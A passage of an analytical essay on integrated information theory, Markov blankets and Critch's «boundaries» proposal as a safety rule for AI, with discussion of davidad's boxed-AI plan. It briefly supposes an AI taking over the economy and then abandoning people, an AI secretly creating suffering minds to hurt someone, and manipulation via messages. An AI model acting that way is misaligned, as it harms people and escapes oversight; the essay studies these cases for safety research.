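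### One winner among overlapping candidates

Integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness that the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi first proposed in 2004, has an explicit rule for choosing among nested candidates. It starts from features that its proponents think every experience has. One is *exclusion*, which means that an experience has definite limits, so a person doesn't have a second, slightly smaller experience at the same time.

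The theory gives each candidate system S a number, φₛ(S), its system integrated information. Roughly, this measures how much the system's present state says about its own past and future states, beyond what would remain if someone cut the system into parts where the cut does least damage. *System Integrated Information* (2022) states the rule for a larger collection of units U:

S* = argmax φₛ(S), over every S within U

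The winner S*, called a *complex*, excludes every candidate that shares a unit with it. The search then continues among the units that remain. Here is how this could work for one person, with invented values:

| Candidate | Ordinary brain | Most links between hemispheres cut |
|---|---|---|
| Left hemisphere | 5 | 5 |
| Right hemisphere | 4 | 4 |
| Whole brain | 8 | 3 |
| Nation | 2 | 2 |
| Complexes in this person | 1 | 2 |

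In the ordinary case, the whole brain wins and excludes both hemispheres and the nation. After the cut, the left hemisphere wins and excludes the whole brain and the nation, but not the right hemisphere, because the two hemispheres share no units. The right hemisphere then wins the next round.

Tononi and Christof Koch defend the rule in *Consciousness* (2014). They argue that if units A, B and C form a complex, A and B can't also form one by themselves, because we would then be counting the difference A makes more than once. This is the same worry as counting one headache many times, and the rule addresses it directly.

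The main objection is that a complex can disappear because of a change elsewhere. If the nation's value rose from 2 to 9, the person would stop being conscious even though nothing in the brain had changed. Schwitzgebel (2014), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, imagines an election with so many ballot measures that the electorate integrates more information than any voter's brain does. At some point, one more postal vote would make every voter unconscious, though they would go on talking and behaving as before. Ties also have an odd result because, according to *System Integrated Information*, overlapping systems that tie for the highest value exclude each other. If the nation's value were exactly 8, the nation and the whole brain would both be excluded, and the person's hemispheres would become two complexes.

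The philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch argued that this dependence on outside matter contradicts the theory's own claim that experience is intrinsic. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, answer that "intrinsic" need only mean independent of any observer's point of view, so outside matter may still affect whether a system is conscious. This removes the contradiction, but it doesn't make the election easier to accept. If moral standing depended on being a complex, someone could take it away from millions of people by organising them more tightly, without harming any of them in a way they could notice.

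The exclusion rule also prevents complexes from overlapping, but it doesn't keep their number small. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) says that the search divides everything into complexes with nothing left over. Barrett and colleagues explain that nearly all of them would be tiny and have almost no experience. They suggest calling these "proto-conscious", which might ease worries about giving rights to too many things. But this needs a threshold of complexity, which the exclusion rule doesn't provide. They also note that the theory has not yet addressed the capacity for suffering, so even a correct list of complexes might not be a list of moral patients.

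Nobody can currently produce that list for a brain. The theory requires searching every way of dividing a system into units, time steps and states, and for each one it needs the probabilities of the next state given only the present state. Barrett and colleagues point out that under many of these divisions a brain's next state also depends on its earlier history. The calculation then has no unique answer.

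### What the inside must model

Friston, the philosopher Wanja Wiese and colleagues call a system "sentient" if it responds to sensory impressions, and they explicitly exclude subjective experience from the definition. Anything with sensory states is sentient in this sense. For consciousness they look for something more, such as internal states that model the future consequences of the system's own actions. Clark similarly says that a bacterium may respond to a chemical gradient in a way its genes have fixed, without predicting anything. Wiese has also proposed a physical condition for consciousness. A conventional computer could simulate a brain's inferences, but causes and effects in its hardware would follow a different pattern from those in the brain, so it might not be conscious.

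These conditions would remove most of the unwanted candidates, including single neurons and volumes of gas, but they are less helpful with the rest. If a whole brain models the consequences of its actions, then the body that contains it does too, and a large part of the brain may as well. All three would also contain the right physical process. A government department that forecasts the effects of a new tax seems to meet the modelling condition, and its staff are not simulated.

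### The United States as a hard case

Schwitzgebel makes his argument about the nation without using blankets. He addresses it to materialists, who think that people are conscious because of how their matter is organised. Most materialists accept that rabbits are conscious, and that aliens who behaved like us would be conscious even if their bodies were very different. Schwitzgebel describes one alien species with detachable limbs that contain most of its brain and communicate by light. In another, ten million insects inside a body like a mammoth's do the work of neurons, and the whole animal enjoys Shakespeare although none of the insects knows of him. Anyone who accepts that these aliens are conscious can't hold that a conscious being must be in one piece, or that none of its parts can be animals.

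Schwitzgebel then compares the United States with a brain. A brain's neurons have about 10¹⁴ connections in total. There are about 3 × 10⁸ Americans, each with about 10⁸ light-sensitive cells in an eye. If other people's actions account for one three-hundredth of what these cells receive, that also makes 10¹⁴ links. The country also uses its information to respond to attacks, feed its members, count its population and announce its positions to other countries. Schwitzgebel thinks it does so with at least the intelligence of a small mammal, and concludes that, if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious.

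The philosophers Schwitzgebel consulted suggested several ways to avoid the conclusion that a nation is conscious. Fred Dretske proposed that a conscious being's representations can't depend on the conscious states of others. Schwitzgebel replies that citizens are parts of the nation, not outsiders who assign meanings to it. David Chalmers suggested, without endorsing it, that the nation owes its abilities mostly to the abilities of its members and only slightly to the relations between them. This seems more promising, because it gives a reason to treat a nation differently from a brain, whose neurons can do very little alone. Applying it would still require a way to measure how much the relations contribute.

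François Kammerer offered another principle for excluding the nation in *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious* (2015). Schwitzgebel objects in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?* that the principle may not exclude all actual groups, makes a group's consciousness depend on structural details inside its members, and looks ad hoc.

A Markov blanket doesn't help either side. Borders, ports and embassies might form an approximate blanket around the United States, but those of the United States, Germany and South Africa together might form one too, and Schwitzgebel doesn't claim that the three countries act as one being. He even leaves open whether the nation's roads and computers belong to its body or its environment. His case for the nation's consciousness rests on what it does, so the strength of that case doesn't depend on where the boundary lies.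 Nor does the case directly establish moral standing, which would also require showing that things can go well or badly for the nation apart from its citizens.

### Two measures on the same small networks

Integrated information and free energy can at least be compared in systems small enough to calculate both. Tanabe (2026), in *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy*, compared them in networks of units that are each 0 or 1. At every step, each unit copies one unit's previous value, and the copy is correct with probability η. In one network, three units, A, B and C, copy each other in a ring. In another, A and B copy each other while C copies itself.

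If all three units are now 1, the two networks give the same probability to every possible next state. They therefore have the same *expected free energy*, a score for predicted futures that is lower when these match what the system prefers and when observations will reveal them clearly. Integrated information differs. For a ring of n units that are all 1, Tanabe proves that

φₛ = min{ 2ηⁿ log₂(2η), −n log₂ η }

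The first quantity is the loss from the relevant cut, which always breaks two links. The second is small when the next state is almost certain. The table below gives the results for η = 0.75 and no preference among future states. The last row is for a pair that the paper doesn't discuss, calculated using Tanabe's rules.

| Candidate | Integrated information | Expected free energy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
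| All three units in the ring | 0.494 | 0.566 |
| A, B and C in the other network | 0 | 0.566 |
| A and B alone | 0.658 | 0.377 |
| B and C alone | 0 | 0.377 |

The exclusion rule would treat the ring as one thing and separate A and B from C. Expected free energy gives no basis for these choices, because here it equals 0.189 bits times the number of units. Picking the candidate with the lowest score would always give a single unit, and picking the highest would always give the whole network.

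Blankets do no better, because all eight states of either network are equally likely in the long run, which makes the three units statistically independent at any instant. Every way of sorting them into inside, blanket and outside therefore satisfies the blanket equation exactly.

Tanabe notes that the calculation covers one step from one state, and that predictions from other states would distinguish the networks. A free-energy model that included the wiring could also distinguish them. The result therefore shows only that this version of free energy leaves out what the exclusion rule requires, not that the theories conflict.

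Langer, van Oostrum and Ay (2024), in *Integrated Information in the Active Inference Framework*, looked for a looser connection. They simulated agents that learned to steer around a track without touching its walls, using internal models with two, three or four binary parts. For each model size, they ran 1,000 agents for 50,000 steps. Agents with lower free energy tended to have more integrated information, and the correlation grew with the size of the model. But the correlation was strong only for an older and simpler measure of integration. The quantity that the exclusion rule now uses had almost no correlation with how surprising each observation was. A few agents with very low free energy also steered badly, spending nearly all their time stuck against a wall.

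Langer and colleagues measured the whole internal model each time, so they didn't test which part of an agent either theory would single out. Kearney (2026), in *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation*, derives parts of an earlier version of integrated information theory from the principle of assuming as little as possible about a system's history beyond the known constraints. The same principle underlies active inference in some systems. This shared mathematical basis might explain the correlations, but two theories can have the same basis and still place an agent's boundaries differently.

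Supporters of the two theories are also comparing them directly. Tononi and Friston both contributed to *Integrated information and predictive processing theories of consciousness* (Corcoran, Haun and colleagues, 2025), a joint review. A related experiment will test whether disabling neurons that are already silent changes what someone experiences, as integrated information theory predicts it can. A positive result would support that theory's account of what an experience is like, but it wouldn't show whether a nation can exclude its citizens.

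### Necessary, sufficient, or a way to count

The claim that every moral patient has a blanket is the easiest to defend. If something can go well or badly for a being, its states must differ in some way from those of its surroundings, or nothing would make a pain its own. Hohwy adds that without a boundary there would be no evidence that an agent exists. But the choice of standard is a problem here, as it was with the gas. A living brain may not have an exact blanket at each instant, and a looser standard excludes hardly anything.

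A blanket isn't a sign of consciousness if empty disks and blocks of gas have one too. Someone might still give a little moral weight to anything that responds to the world through a blanket, as a precaution, because we don't know what produces experience, there may be no sharp line between a cell's responses and ours, and people have often been wrong to deny that others can suffer. But ignorance about consciousness is a reason to look for actual signs of it. The precaution could also justify harming a person for the sake of the hundred billion neurons, because their small weights would add up.

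The case for using blankets to count moral patients is strongest when a brain is divided. Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the main bundle of fibres between the hemispheres. Each hemisphere then receives some information that the other lacks, and describing their blankets specifies precisely which routes between them remain. But the left hemisphere, the right hemisphere and the whole brain each have a blanket both before and after the operation, so the number of blankets doesn't change. Using integrated information could change the count from one moral patient to two, as in the invented figures above, but nobody can yet calculate it for either half of a real brain.

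## A person's boundary as a safety rule for AI

A safety rule for AI could start with people and leave the harder questions about neurons and nations for later. The rule might require a powerful AI to stay out of every person's boundary, but it would have to define where the boundary is and what counts as crossing it. Andrew Critch offered a definition of both in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*. Chris Lakin summarised Critch's definition in *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*. Lakin and David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher who publishes as davidad, hope to use such a definition to specify what it means for a person to be safe.

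### Protecting people without knowing what they want

The more obvious approach, telling an AI which outcomes are good, is difficult because people disagree about that, they change their minds, and nobody has managed to write down everything they care about. A rule about boundaries could leave most of those questions to the people it protects. A surgeon who has to ask before cutting doesn't need to know why a patient refuses. Lakin (2024), in *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*, makes a similar point about a bacterium, which we can respect by leaving its membrane intact, without finding out what it prefers.

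Critch adds that such a rule might be easier to agree on, because mutual information and causation mean the same thing to parties with very different goals. A norm that relies only on them might therefore emerge among many kinds of living systems. He calls this speculation but suspects there is a theorem behind it. He also cites the Belmont Report, an American code of research ethics, which requires scientists to respect the autonomy of the people they study.

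In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), davidad made boundaries part of a plan in which an AI would propose a course of action and software would check it against a model of the world and a list of safety conditions before anyone carried it out. His *deontic sufficiency hypothesis* is that people could understand such a list, that it is feasible to satisfy, and that satisfying it would make humanity very likely to survive. He was optimistic mainly because Critch and others had made progress in defining boundaries. He also pointed out that laws have reduced a lot of harm by defining a few clearly bad things fairly precisely.

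The plan promises less than a full account of human values would. According to an explanation quoted in Lakin's *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023), the AI could keep people from dying of violence or pandemics but probably not of cancer, because a tumour grows inside the patient's boundary. *Safety first* defends this lower ambition by arguing that safety only requires the absence of active harm, which may be easier to achieve than everything people want from AI.

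### Inside, outside and two kinds of boundary

Critch divides the complete state of the world at each moment into four parts:

| Symbol | Critch's name | In a person, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| V | Viscera | Organs, thoughts and memories |
| A | Active boundary, which the inside mostly controls | Speech and muscle movements |
| P | Passive boundary, which the environment mostly controls | What the eyes, ears and skin register |
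| E | Environment | Everything else |

Critch's division is close to Friston's division into internal, active, sensory and external states, but Critch rejects the idea that living things minimise free energy. He thinks many organisms settle for what is good enough, and that they last because they tend to keep themselves working as decision-makers.

Scott Garrabrant, another alignment researcher, liked the proposal but doubted that a boundary's features divide so neatly between its two sides. During a handshake, for example, both people control the pressure on each palm. Critch suggested assigning each feature to whichever side controls it more, using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing credit among joint contributors. Garrabrant agreed this would produce a division but wasn't convinced the resulting categories were natural.

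Critch then defines leakage in each direction:

Infil(φ) := Agg_{t≥0} Mut_{W^ω∼φ}((Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁); Eₜ | (Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ))

Exfil(φ) := Agg_{t≥0} Mut_{W^ω∼φ}((Pₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁); Vₜ | (Aₜ, Pₜ, Eₜ))

Here φ is a probability distribution over complete histories of the world, W^ω is the set of those histories, and Mut is conditional mutual information. Agg combines the results for all time steps into one number, for instance by averaging them or taking the largest.

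*Infiltration* measures how much knowing the environment helps us predict what the person's inside and active boundary will do next, if we already know the present state of the inside and the whole boundary. *Exfiltration* measures how much knowing the inside helps us predict what the environment and the passive boundary will do next, if we already know the present state of everything outside it. A brain scanner that detects a decision before the person speaks or moves would raise exfiltration, which Lakin associates with a loss of privacy.

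These measures look one step ahead, so they differ from both state blankets and path blankets. In the one-way chain from e to b to m, the present value of b didn't screen off e from m, but Critch's measure also conditions on the present value of m. In a step-by-step version of the chain, the next value of m depends only on the present values of b and m, so infiltration is zero. A living thing far from equilibrium can therefore pass this test even if it has no exact state blanket.

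A block of the grid can also pass this test, with its two rings as the active and passive boundaries and no leakage in either direction.

Critch's definition of a living system also requires the boundary and the inside to make decisions that keep the system going. But he defines a decision rule as any function that takes the present V, A and P and gives probabilities for the next V and A. The laws of heat flow supply such a function for a rock, and the function keeps describing the rock until the rock breaks. Critch says that a well-fitting rule doesn't show that a system makes good decisions, but in the rock's case it also doesn't show that the system makes any decisions.

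### Six cases

Suppose an AI must keep infiltration into every person close to zero. We can test this rule on simple cases in which an outside event has a 50% chance of happening and the person can't foresee whether it will.

| What may happen outside | Infiltration | Would people usually object? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone stabs a person | 1 bit | Yes |
| A surgeon makes a cut that the patient agreed to | 1 bit | No |
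| A statement that the person hears is a lie | 0 | Yes |
| Someone takes away the person's food | 0 | Yes |
| Someone locks the person's door | 0 | Yes |
| A drill bores into a rock | 1 bit | No |

In the stabbing example, the wound shows whether the stabbing happened, and nothing in the person's earlier state did, so infiltration is one bit. This assumes that the passive boundary consists of the skin and the senses. If it were instead whatever occupies a thin layer of space around the body, the blade would enter the boundary first and affect the inside only through it. With short enough time steps, infiltration would then be zero. Critch says that his four parts needn't be regions of space, and this case shows why they shouldn't be.

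A surgeon's scalpel affects tissue as directly as an attacker's knife, and the formula has no term for the patient's agreement. Surgery can even leak more than a stabbing, because a hundred unpredictable choices between two equally likely cuts add up to 100 bits. If Agg takes the largest value at any step, the operation and the stabbing score the same. If Agg averages over every second of an 80-year life, a one-bit stabbing adds only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ bits per second, which an AI could easily overlook.

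A listener's new beliefs depend on the words they hear and what they already think. Once we know both, knowing whether the statement is true doesn't help us predict the listener's next state. A lie that costs someone their savings therefore leaks as little across their boundary as a friendly warning does.

Lakin counts resistance to manipulation as part of a mind's safety, and davidad calls advertising a weak point of the approach. As one remedy, davidad suggests forbidding autonomous superhuman AI systems from communicating with people. Other AI systems of roughly human ability would reject any action those systems proposed that they could interpret as a meaningful message. A commenter replied that this was probably unrealistic because states and companies have strong incentives to influence people.

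A starving body uses up its own reserves, so its decline follows from its present state without anything having to cross the boundary. For this reason, davidad would also give an AI some positive goals, such as providing clean water and food and keeping the atmosphere fit to live in. But he doesn't count withholding a cure as a boundary violation, because an omission has no counterfactual impact.

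A commenter on Lakin's compilation describes the same problem on a larger scale. An AI could take over the whole economy, wait until people no longer know how to run it, and then stop maintaining it. Lakin answers that if the AI had agreed to support people, breaking the agreement would be a kind of theft. That may be right, but the wrong would then be breaking a promise, which infiltration doesn't measure.

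The person finds out that the door is locked by pushing it and feeling the resistance through the skin. If we count the hand's position as part of the active boundary, the door does leak, because it directly determines whether the hand moves forward. But a table that someone leans on leaks in the same way, so the measure still doesn't distinguish being locked in from leaning on a table.

A drill changes the inside of a rock in a way that the rock's surface didn't reveal beforehand. This is the same leak as in the stabbing, because nothing in the formula depends on who or what is inside. If an AI applied the rule to everything with a boundary, the rule would forbid it from doing ordinary things such as digging a well.

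### When a certain stabbing leaks nothing

Another problem is that the size of the leak depends on how likely the stabbing was. At even odds the leak is one bit, and at a probability of 1% it is about 0.08 bits. If the stabbing was certain, the leak is zero, because there was nothing left to learn about whether it would happen. An AI that had firmly decided to stab someone would therefore score better than one that tossed a coin to decide, as long as φ reflected its decision.

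A causal reading avoids this. We ask what would happen to the person if an experimenter moved the knife at random, rather than what we would learn from watching it. If the experimenter is equally likely to thrust the knife or hold it still, the answer is one bit, however likely the stabbing really was, but someone still has to choose which interventions to consider.

In a comment on Lakin's *Agent membranes* post, davidad gives a related definition. He starts with a simplified causal model of a person in which influences enter only through the usual channels. An action pierces the boundary if it makes this model predict worse than the best model that has the same variables but also allows influences to cross the boundary. Suppose the simplified model gives someone in a quiet room a one-in-a-thousand chance of a wound in the next minute. If an AI then stabs them, the simplified model predicts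 about 10 bits worse than a model that includes the knife. The stabbing therefore counts as piercing the boundary even if it was certain to happen.

It may also count imprisonment as a violation. Davidad thinks encasing an occupied house in concrete would probably pierce the boundary, because we normally expect people to be able to walk to a nearby street. But he adds that pouring more concrete around someone already trapped would cause no further error. This is a drawback of defining violations by what is normal, since any mistreatment common enough for the model to predict no longer counts. He acknowledges a similar problem with advertising, where the familiar methods are already bad.

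These causal tests don't help with the other cases, because a lie still affects a person through their ears and a drill operated at random still changes the rock.

### Whose boundaries count

The easiest way to keep the rule from protecting a rock is to list whose boundaries it covers and leave rocks out. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), a dialogue with Lakin, davidad confirms that he means the boundaries of moral patients, mainly humans, but to some degree also animals and plants, and perhaps nations and institutions. Lakin remarks elsewhere that many possible Markov blankets are not ones people value.

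A commenter on *Agent membranes* accepted this but thought that two friends who work well together form a shared being with its own boundary, and that the same is true of a family, a company or a city. The commenter wanted a formula that gives every boundary some weight and individual humans most of it, without anyone having to write that in. Lakin asked why we shouldn't write it in. The commenter replied that this might do as a backstop, but a fixed list could leave out dogs, or people outside the state that drew it up.

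The commenter is right that people can be harmed by the destruction of a friendship or a family. But protecting a marriage's boundary can conflict with protecting a spouse's. An AI that protected the marriage too strongly might stop one spouse from leaving, and the leakage measures would not show that this was wrong. We would have to know what the marriage is worth to the people in it, and the rule was supposed to make that kind of knowledge unnecessary.

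Individual boundaries raise questions of value as well. Commenters on these posts ask when a baby acquires its own boundary, whether euthanasia violates one, and how much alcohol one can give someone before violating theirs. Everyone also breathes in carbon dioxide that other people breathe out, so the limit on what may cross a boundary can't be zero. The harm a substance does is a more natural basis for setting that limit than the amount of information it carries.

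### Permission and the power to refuse

Critch begins his discussion of consent with two single-celled paramecia, Alex and Bailey, which open their boundaries to exchange DNA. Alex's DNA can cross Bailey's boundary without violating it if Bailey's own decision rule keeps operating and leads Bailey to open up.

Another commenter pointed out that cells let in some viruses much as they let in nutrients, so it is hard to say why only the virus violates the boundary without mentioning what the cell prefers. On Critch's account, the difference could be that a nutrient helps the cell's decision rule keep working, while a virus may take over the cell and end it.

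Surgery is harder, because a patient under anaesthetic isn't deciding anything. The surgeon relies on permission the patient gave earlier, so the rule needs some way to carry a past decision forward. Critch's idea of "boundary protocols" might provide one, and davidad gives surgery as the standard example of why they matter. Without them, an overzealous AI guardian could stop a cancer patient from having an operation they wanted. But davidad doesn't yet see how to fill in the mathematics.

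Lakin thinks consent doesn't always cancel a violation. *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) describes an "autonomy trap", in which people agree to share their data and AI systems then use it to make predictions that restrict their options in unrelated areas of life. A rule that required only permission at the moment of crossing a person's boundary would allow this.

Lakin also distinguishes violating a boundary from dissolving it. *Boundary violations vs boundary dissolution* (2024) contrasts injecting someone with harmless saline and injecting them with poison. Both cross the boundary, but only the poison destroys the person's capacity to maintain one. Burglary and arson differ in the same way. Lakin considers preventing dissolution more important. Infiltration can't distinguish the two cases, because an unforeseen injection with a 50% chance of happening leaks one bit whatever is in the syringe.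 A commenter pointed out that the difference may be one of degree, because several forced injections a day would leave a person with little control over their body even if each was harmless.

If the capacity to keep a boundary is what matters, an AI could also help strengthen that capacity. In *Protecting agent boundaries* (2024), Lakin imagines a cat stabbed with a sword. This requires a sword, which must reach the cat, and a cat that fails to dodge or resist it. Most protection removes the threat or keeps it away, but protection can also make the potential victim harder to hurt, as with vaccines, encryption or an AI assistant that filters out manipulative messages. *Plausibility of cyborgism for protecting boundaries?* compares this to letting a child grow stronger instead of keeping it indoors all day.

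Such an assistant could help with lies, which the leakage measures don't detect. But it would also control much of what its user hears, so the user would have to trust it more than most of the people it screens. People may also use stronger defences to attack others, a worry Lakin shares. Encryption is an exception, because it protects a message without giving its owner any means of attack.

### Harm that never reaches the victim

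*A necessary Membrane formalism feature* describes a harm that no boundary of this kind would register. An AI wants to hurt a man called Steve, so it creates minds he would care about, makes them suffer and never tells him. Steve's actions and experiences don't change. The AI doesn't need access to his thoughts either, because somebody who knew him could tell it what he cares about.

Extending Steve's boundary to include everything that matters to him could lead to conflicts, because other people would need the same extension, and two people who care deeply about the same historical monument may want incompatible things done with it. The post argues that patching individual gaps won't work either, because a clever AI would find others that its designers could not imagine. It concludes that Steve's boundary must also cover the process by which the AI acquires preferences about him, because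 otherwise nothing prevents the AI from wanting to hurt him. The post presents this condition as necessary but far from sufficient.

The argument is aimed at an AI that acts on its own and takes its goals from billions of people. It is weaker against davidad's proposal, which would keep a superintelligent system boxed and use it only to produce plans for limited tasks. Even so, if the system produced a plan that secretly created suffering minds, that plan would pass a check that looked only at the boundaries of existing people.

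A sceptic in the discussion of *Agent membranes* expects every definition of the boundary to fail in one of two ways. Either there will be easy ways to torture or destroy someone without piercing the boundary, or the boundary will be so broad that people constantly pierce one another's. Only implied consent could then separate acceptable crossings from unacceptable ones, and the boundary wouldn't help. Another commenter objected that nobody has shown this for every possible definition. If the definition counts only infiltration, the example of the missing food shows the first kind of failure.

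A boundary rule could add a list of protected beings, some basic supplies, a way to give and withdraw permission and a test for deception without becoming a full theory of human values. It would still leave most questions about how to live to the people concerned. *Boundaries for formalizing an MVP morality* (2023) includes a proposal by davidad that combines two of these additions. A "night-watchman" AI would judge the state of the world by its worst-off citizen, counting both violations of that citizen's boundary and any lack of basic resources, such as food. But even this simple score depends on a moral judgement, because it treats a small violation of everyone's boundary as better than a larger violation of one person's.

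### Attempts to build such a rule

No published work from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested Critch's leakage measures as a constraint on what an AI does. Some recent projects enforce or test other kinds of boundaries. In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), an AI agent must obey hard limits that come from its instructions, from outside norms and from other parties whose boundaries bind it. A consent gate and an "action firewall" enforce these limits. Neither learns, and the limits change only with explicit approval. This gives consent a definite place in the design, but the limits are stated in advance rather than discovered with a statistical test.

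*AgentBoundary* (2026) tests whether AI agents that use software tools can complete authorised work and still stop before causing harm. Its boundary separates permitted actions from harmful ones, so it has nothing to do with screening off. Across 2,787 families of tasks, no system consistently did well at both completing the work and blocking hidden harms. Adding a component that corrects the agent's reasoning increased the authorised work completed in all ten configurations tested, and in eight of them the agent blocked hidden harms at least as well as before.

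The closest work to Critch's definition is a program that looks for boundaries but doesn't enforce them. In *Unsupervised agent discovery*, Zarncke (2025) simulated simple controllers in a shared environment and recorded all their variables without labeling which belonged to which controller. The program groups variables that carry information about one another and tests whether each group has a blanket, allowing a little leakage. If the test fails, it tries again with fewer groups. Finally, it sorts each group's variables into sensory, active and internal ones.

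The program quickly merged controllers that shared resources or otherwise interacted. It also treated separate solar panels as one agent when they all responded to sunlight in the same way. Merging agents that interact would be a serious fault in a rule meant to protect each person in a group of friends, though the commenter who thought that friends form a shared being might welcome it. Zarncke also notes that the method needs detailed observations of an agent's internal states, which nobody can make for a human being. Critch's infiltration has the same difficulty, because calculating it requires the complete state of a person's inside at every moment, and observing that much would itself cause a great deal of exfiltration.
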